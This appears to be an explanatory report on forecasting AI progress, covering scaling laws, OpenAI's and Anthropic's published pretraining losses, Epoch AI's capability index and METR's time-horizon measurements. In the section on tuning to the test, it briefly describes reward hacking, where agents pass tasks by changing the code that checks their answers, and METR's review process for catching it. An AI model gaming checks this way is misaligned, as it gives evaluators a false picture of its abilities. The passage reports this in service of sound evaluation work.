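- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the weights of the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word.
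- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It isn't zero, because several different words could reasonably follow "Her favourite colour is".
- A and B set how much loss comes from the model's limited size and from its limited data.
- α and β set how fast those two parts shrink as N and D grow.

To find the constants, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit the formula to the results. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 with more than 400 models, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

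Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times as much computation. Repeating that increase, starting from Chinchilla, gives the following.

| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
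| 1 | 1.937 | – |
| 100 | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| 10,000 | 1.752 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 0.031 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power roughly halves the part of the loss that lies above the floor E. Each step therefore needs a hundred times more computing power than the one before and reduces the loss by half as much. Even if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the curve of loss over time should slowly flatten. If the curve gets steeper instead, something else has changed.

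The law lets developers predict the result of a large training run from small ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

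Forecasters can't tell from a predicted loss which abilities a model will have. Loss is an average over every token in the test data, so one model might lower it by getting better at guessing where a programmer puts line breaks, and another by working out what the program is for. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Nobody had picked out that value beforehand. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), made the same point about the whole scale. Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Forecasters can work with that range, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague to score.

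### Reinforcement learning and computing power at the time of use

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect its effects. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says that, roughly, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

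Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that sustained "long, log-linear performance improvement". Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points to a score. If the first tenfold increase raises a score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original computing power.

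Scaling up reinforcement learning is affordable at first. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, spending ten times as much on it raises the whole budget by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. So a company that starts using reinforcement learning on a large scale can expect a burst of progress that will be hard to repeat.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. A popular alternative is that AI agents had begun to help with Anthropic's research, but agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain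 OpenAI's speed-up. The data are sparse, so the reinforcement-learning explanation is plausible but not established.

The effects of reinforcement learning are also hard to separate from those of computing power at the time of use. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, at about the time capabilities began to rise faster. One measure in its analysis, an index based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working within such limits. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning depend a good deal on what developers choose to train for.

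Longer answers also raise a worry about cost. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for every long answer. If recent progress came mainly from spending ever more on each task, it would soon become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of it didn't. A reader of the piece proposed comparing how fast the cost per task doubles with how fast the length of the tasks doubles. If a model handles a task twice as long for twice the money, its cost per hour of human work stays the same and the trend can continue. If the cost quadruples, the model becomes less competitive with people each time the tasks double in length.

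### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency multiplies what developers get from the other sources. It includes better network designs, training methods and choices of data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. That is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which is close to the factor of two to six that Bengio and colleagues give.

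More recent disclosures suggest that efficiency has mattered more than many outsiders assumed. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer and that people often overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records for capability, were therefore trained with less than about five times GPT-4's computing power.

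Magic, a smaller company, has reported even larger savings. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with about one fiftieth of the operations. The run cost around $0.5 million and used about half as much computing power as training GPT-3. A run ten times larger then beat every public open-weight base model at predicting text. These results concern pretraining, and a model that predicts text equally well won't necessarily be as good an assistant after the later stages of training.

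Efficiency is hard to sum up in one number because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might make a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A researcher who measured the gain on small models would miss most of it. Efficiency and computing power are also not fully separate sources of progress, because developers who stopped training larger models would lose some of the gains from algorithms that help only at large scale.

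### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep such figures secret. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors could use them to see where OpenAI stands, but he wanted developers to have a shared measure on which to base limits. Under such limits, a developer wouldn't let its loss fall below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

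OpenAI tested all the models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training, so memorised answers can't have helped them. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff calling the internal codebase "a very good held out" test because they know it isn't public. The staff also joke that a model is its loss on that code.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Raschka calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct token, or about 40% for GPT-4's loss of 0.91.

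If the 0.91 were in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, the answer would be 53% instead. GPT-4's technical report provides a rough check. It plotted the model's loss on OpenAI's code in bits per word, and the value was a little above 1. A loss of 0.91 in natural units is 1.31 bits, which fits, though the two tests may have used different code or units of text.

The table takes OpenAI's values from overfeed.news and the values for four more models from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column shows Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score to make models from different years comparable.

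| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Model with the first groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 46.8% | – |

A typical probability of 40% is a geometric mean, not the share of tokens the model got right, so a few very surprising tokens count heavily. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket, but a few depend on understanding what the programmer wanted. A seemingly small rise from 40% to 47% may come in large part from better predictions of those few difficult tokens.

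GPT-4's perplexity, e^L, is about 2.5, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. In the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, perplexity would be almost exactly 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

### The reports of a limit in late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. People who followed AI argued about whether scaling had hit a limit.

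The published losses show that the reports were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only about 0.01. Mowshowitz sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, was an exception, but the loss returned to roughly its earlier level with OpenAI's next models.

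A prediction that AI progress was about to stop would still have been badly wrong. The capability index rose from 127 to 149 between GPT-4o and o3, although the two models have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower on the index. At that time, reinforcement learning and reasoning improved capability more than a large step in pretraining did.

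The plateau also wasn't a general limit on pretraining. OpenAI's loss later fell well below it, so it can't have been the floor E in the scaling law. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR update reporting that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026. OpenAI's trouble seems to have been partly specific to the company. The reports of late 2024 were good information about one source of progress at one company, but were easy to misread as news about the whole field.

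### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

Cotra and Denain derived the sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

A year-ahead forecast depends heavily on the choice of rate. From 0.76, the loss would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would need about 2.7 years at the old one. The ratio of seven between the rates is uncertain, partly because only a few models came after the break. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The old rate of 0.022 a year also includes the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the loss fell more slowly than that between GPT-4 and the break.

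The shape of the curve may come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new method produces 5% fewer tokens, the same total error is spread over fewer of them, so the loss per token goes up. A model that would have scored 0.86 under the old method would score 0.905. This could hide real progress in 2024 and make the plateau look flatter than it was. The tokenization change can't explain a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the method again.

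Critics have also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code without making them better in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found little sign of this in open-weight models. It measured loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and the main result didn't depend on which one Ivanov used. OpenAI's models might behave differently, but Ivanov's finding makes the 2026 fall more likely to be real.

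A second possibility is that the results of several years of ordinary research arrived together. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers this the default explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the code name of a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw also says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. Once OpenAI solved those problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then train larger models on computing power it already had. Spud came five or six months before GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the schedule is feasible.

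The scaling law gives a rough test of whether the total fall is surprising. Suppose the floor E for OpenAI's code is 0.5, and the loss above it halves with each hundredfold increase in computing power, as in DeepMind's fit. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 20 times as much computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms. With a floor of 0.6, it takes about 80 times as much. Over the three and a half years after GPT-4, these estimates work out to growth by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. Efficiency alone has probably grown about that fast. By this calculation, OpenAI made ordinary progress over the whole period, but most of it came in the last year.

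GPT-4.5 suggests the opposite. In *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff describe a convention in which each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in computing power, so half a version would be about tenfold. That step lowered the loss by only 0.034. Lowering it further to 0.76 would take more than three further tenfold steps, or over 2,000 times the computing power, even if each step lowered the loss by the same amount. The calculation from DeepMind's fit gives 12 to 40 times for the same fall. OpenAI can't have expanded its training runs 2,000-fold in under two years, so if the GPT-4.5 comparison is the better guide, most of the improvement in 2026 must have come from new algorithms or data. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the question.

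AI systems may have contributed to those new algorithms, in which case the fall could be an early sign of the research feedback loop. But the timing makes it unlikely that AI contributions explain the start of the fall. A model that was ready in March 2026 after a run of three or four months must have been designed by about the end of 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Agents could have contributed more to the models that followed. Pachocki also says that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come in 2027, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't think it has already happened.

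Delayed research and larger training runs are probably the best explanation for most of the fall in loss, with some help from AI towards the end. This uncertainty matters for forecasting because a research backlog runs out, after which the loss should go back to falling slowly, whereas an AI feedback loop could maintain or increase the pace. So far there's no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's chart ends with an unreleased model from November that has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, though Cotra and Denain left this model out of their fit.

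### Anthropic's record and the disagreement with capability scores

On December 4, Anthropic published its own losses for models from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, in overall capability. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had no comparable plateau beforehand.

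This is some evidence for the backlog explanation. Both companies had capable agents to help with their research, so if AI assistance were the main cause, we would expect a similar break at both. The break was sharper at the company whose pretraining had stalled, which looks more like catching up. But the comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies and relies on different tests.

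Kaplan published the curve partly to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but oaoage scores their capability at 130, 133 and 140. Developers can also shift the loss by changing the training data or the test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to a token that does occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to improve models.

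Techkoll describes a METR note of December 5 in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich report that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index began rising faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply. This is puzzling if pretraining produces much of a model's intelligence, because the scores should then have sped up. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. This ability and the ability that comes from pretraining can improve at different times.

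Models can write at length on both indices, so a score reflects both pretraining and the ability to use long reasoning. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models learned to make much better use of long reasoning while their pretraining did not improve. In 2026 pretraining improved quickly, and if the use of extra tokens improved more slowly than before, scores could have stayed on their earlier trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. It explains why extending the capability trend would have produced better forecasts than tracking pretraining loss, both when pretraining stalled and when it recovered.

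### How much a stall in pretraining would cost

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would remain if pretraining stopped improving. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fitted their ECI scores as a function of the pretrained model's loss and the release date. The coefficient on the release date shows how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss.

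Sources other than lower loss added an estimated 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so those sources accounted for about 52% of the pace (interval 35% to 75%). If we take this estimate at face value, a forecaster who learned that pretraining had stalled everywhere should cut the expected gain over the next year by about half.

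Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and the estimated slowdown could be too large or too small. Developers whose pretraining had stalled would move people and chips to the other sources of progress, so progress would slow by less than half. But open-weight developers often learn from stronger models, including by training on their output. Some of the yearly gain at a fixed loss may come from this, and that part would shrink if the leading models also improved more slowly.

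OpenAI's own stall slowed its progress less than this estimate would suggest. In the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, the company's capability score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is faster than the scores of open-weight models have risen with all sources of progress contributing. Large-scale reinforcement learning was new then and cost little relative to the rest of the budget, but a company whose pretraining stalled in 2027 would already have adopted it.

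## Reading a trend from tests of capability

The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are hard to interpret without knowing how much better a model has to be to gain one point. Anyone who extends a line through such scores also assumes that a point represents the same improvement in 2026 as in 2024. Forecasters rely mostly on two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both show rapid improvement, but the rate depends a good deal on which tasks the testers choose, which curve they fit and where they start it.

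### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

Benchmarks saturate, so no single one can track models for long. The ECI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams in which candidates don't all answer the same questions.

The method gives each AI model a number for ability and each test a number for difficulty. Each test also gets a number for discrimination, which is how sharply its results separate strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then:

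expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the test's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the test's discrimination.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 73%, two units above gets 88%, and one unit below gets 27%. Epoch AI gives this formula for an index of mathematical ability in which each item is a single question. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

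A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores. This works because some models were tested on more than one benchmark. If a 2024 model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is, and Epoch AI can then compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models came out almost 14 months apart, so each of the 20 points between them represents about three weeks of progress at that pace.

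The ranking of models on such an index is more reliable than the distances between them. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight trend into a curve without changing the order of the models. The logistic formula is a sensible way to set the distances, but the next ten points may not be as useful to an employer as the last ten. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at code and poor at long documents gets an intermediate score that depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

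### Log-odds and saturation

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the item-response formula, the log-odds of a correct answer equal a × (θ − b). If ability, θ, rises steadily, the log-odds also rise steadily, but the percentage chance of a correct answer rises unevenly.

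| Rise in score | Percentage points gained | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as large as one from 10% to 12%. Todd's rule of thumb that each doubling of a score is equal progress works at low scores because the odds there are nearly the same as the probability. Near the top of the scale, each halving of the share of wrong answers is likewise about equal progress.

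Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 2% last year and is 10% now. Adding another 8 points gives a forecast of 18% for next year. In log-odds, the score rose by 1.69, and another rise of that size gives 38%. If the log-odds kept rising at that rate, the scores in the following years would be 77%, 95% and 99%. The yearly gains of 8, 28, 39, 18 and 4 points all come from equal improvements in ability, but someone watching only the percentages might report a breakthrough in the third year and a stall in the fifth.

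Saturation makes the last part of this curve almost useless. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 97% to 98% changes them by 0.42, so one point of noise shifts the log-odds about ten times as much near the top. The answer key is also wrong for some questions. If it is wrong for 3% of them, a perfect model will score around 97% and look no better than a model that makes real mistakes.

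Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. For one of its indices, Epoch AI subtracts the score a model would get by guessing and rescales the rest, up to the highest score it considers possible. GPQA Diamond, for example, offers four answers to each question, so guessing earns 25%. The best models scored 36% in 2023, which becomes about 15% after that correction (11 of the 75 points that guessing can't earn).

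### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit, the time a person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts.

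An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls as the human time goes up:

chance of success = σ(k × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of human working time in place of the estimated difficulty. For example, if k were 0.6 and the horizon five hours, the agent would have a 50% chance on a five-hour task, 35% on a ten-hour task and 80% on a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon would therefore be one hour, so a reader who confused the two horizons would be wrong by a factor of five.

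Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every five-hour task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

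METR rejects the inference that these horizons mean AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign of this. The people METR times have little or no background on the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score.

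### What the doubling time depends on

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about ten for 3.6 months. A horizon of five hours would grow to 16 hours after one year and 54 after two at the slower rate, or to 50 hours and then more than 500 at the faster rate.

METR's own estimates cover an even wider range. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the growth they imply.

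| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds the 196 days to seven months. The new estimate reuses results from the old tasks for the years before 2023, which partly explains why the top row didn't change.

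Most of the spread comes from the starting date, because progress was faster in later years. But the choice of tasks also matters. The new task set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

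The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger gain.

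The leading models passed through that easy stretch in 2024. METR's new estimates put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at 57 minutes, a doubling about every 2.7 months. Over the next nine months the horizon reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling every 3.6 months. This slowdown fits Fithian's result, but three noisy measurements can't establish the pattern. Because part of the 89-day figure may reflect the tasks rather than a burst of progress, it's a poor basis for forecasting from a horizon of several hours.

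Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend much less than they affect the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts and for times based on few attempts or on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people, however, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

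If every human time were too short by a factor of 2.3, horizons of two and four hours would really be 4.6 and 9.2 hours. The second would still be double the first, so the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the available data can't rule out, in which METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

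Saturation affects time horizons too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The uncertainty about the model's horizon was therefore as large as the change a forecaster would be trying to predict over a year. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

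### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, its own index of mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

- One straight line for all models.
- Two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.
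- A straight line with at most one bend, if the data justified it.
- A line that steepens slowly, in proportion to a logarithm.
- A quadratic curve.
- A power law.
- An exponential curve.
- A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from the scores of the following six months. Then it added the next observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the test. More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also varied how it counted models, for example by tracking the best score on each day, and reached the same broad conclusions.

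Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But when Epoch AI removed individual observations, other accelerating curves sometimes predicted best. It concluded that progress had accelerated but could not settle on a growth rate.

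This matters more for some forecasts than for others. Suppose, for example, that an index scored 0 two years ago, 10 a year ago and 25 today. The straight line in the table approximates those scores, while the other curves pass through them exactly.

| Curve | In one year | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 37 | 49 | 74 |
| Straight line with a bend a year ago | 40 | 55 | 85 |
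| Quadratic | 45 | 70 | 135 |
| Exponential | 48 | 81 | 208 |
| Hyperbola | 50 | 100 | infinite |

The accelerating curves differ by only 10 points after one year, which is easily within the noise of a new index. After four years, one gives a score of 85 and another gives an infinite score. Someone forecasting only the test score a year ahead therefore doesn't need to know which curve is right, but the curve's shape matters much more for claims about 2030.

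Curves that level off are even harder to test for. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of one looks like exponential growth, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore good evidence about the recent past but almost no evidence about where a limit might be.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. That may reflect the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools, or a lack of data, since Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into human working times and also finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. Its human times are language models' estimates rather than measurements, so it is weak independent support.

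### A faster trend or a one-off gain

Plotting each company separately gives slightly different trends. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning at different times. To see how that would affect a chart of the best available model, suppose two companies normally gain 15 points a year, and each has one year when it gains 30.

| End of year | Company A | Company B | Better of the two |
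|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 130 | 115 | 130 |
| 2025 | 145 | 130 | 145 |
| 2026 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Company B's progress doubles in 2026 only because B is catching up, and the best available model improves by the usual 15 points. An observer inside B might well mistake the doubling for something new. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration is no reason to expect faster progress in the field as a whole.

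The example also implies that the best score would return to its old pace after 2024, but it hasn't on these measures. The reasoning models in Epoch AI's study stayed on a steeper line into 2026, and METR's doubling time is still far below seven months. The one-off explanation accounts fairly well for the difference in timing between the two companies, but it can't by itself explain why progress has stayed fast for so long.

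Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports more direct evidence about Anthropic. METR found that scores on the company's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. METR's investigators believe that AI's help with research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

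The published scores can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so a jump would be natural. dprkay notes that the error bars are very big and the apparent change could even be noise.

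The recent trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year. Anthropic's models should gain about that much in the next 12 months if this faster pace lasts, but only about 15 points if the speed-up was a one-off and the old pace returns.

### Tuning to the test

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists follow, and they can train models on similar problems, even without leaked answers. A model that has practised thousands of contest-style mathematics problems will do better on a new contest, but the improvement may be weak evidence of its ability to plan a research project. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately tried to improve.

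When a benchmark becomes too easy, testers write a harder one, usually aimed a little beyond what current models can do. dprkay suggests that this back-and-forth might tend to produce straight lines on a combined index. If so, the trend would be steady partly because of how people write tests, and forecasters would be wrong to treat it as a law of AI progress.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by changing the code that checks their answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models and keyword searches, and then several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. This work is part of the reason an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR also skips some models, so the latest point on its chart isn't always the best model available.

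### Tasks that a computer can't mark

METR's update of November 20, 2026 dealt with two of these problems by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the level is less certain than the trend. Still, the new figure is at least consistent with the older ones, since a doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 would reach 40 hours after about ten and a half months.

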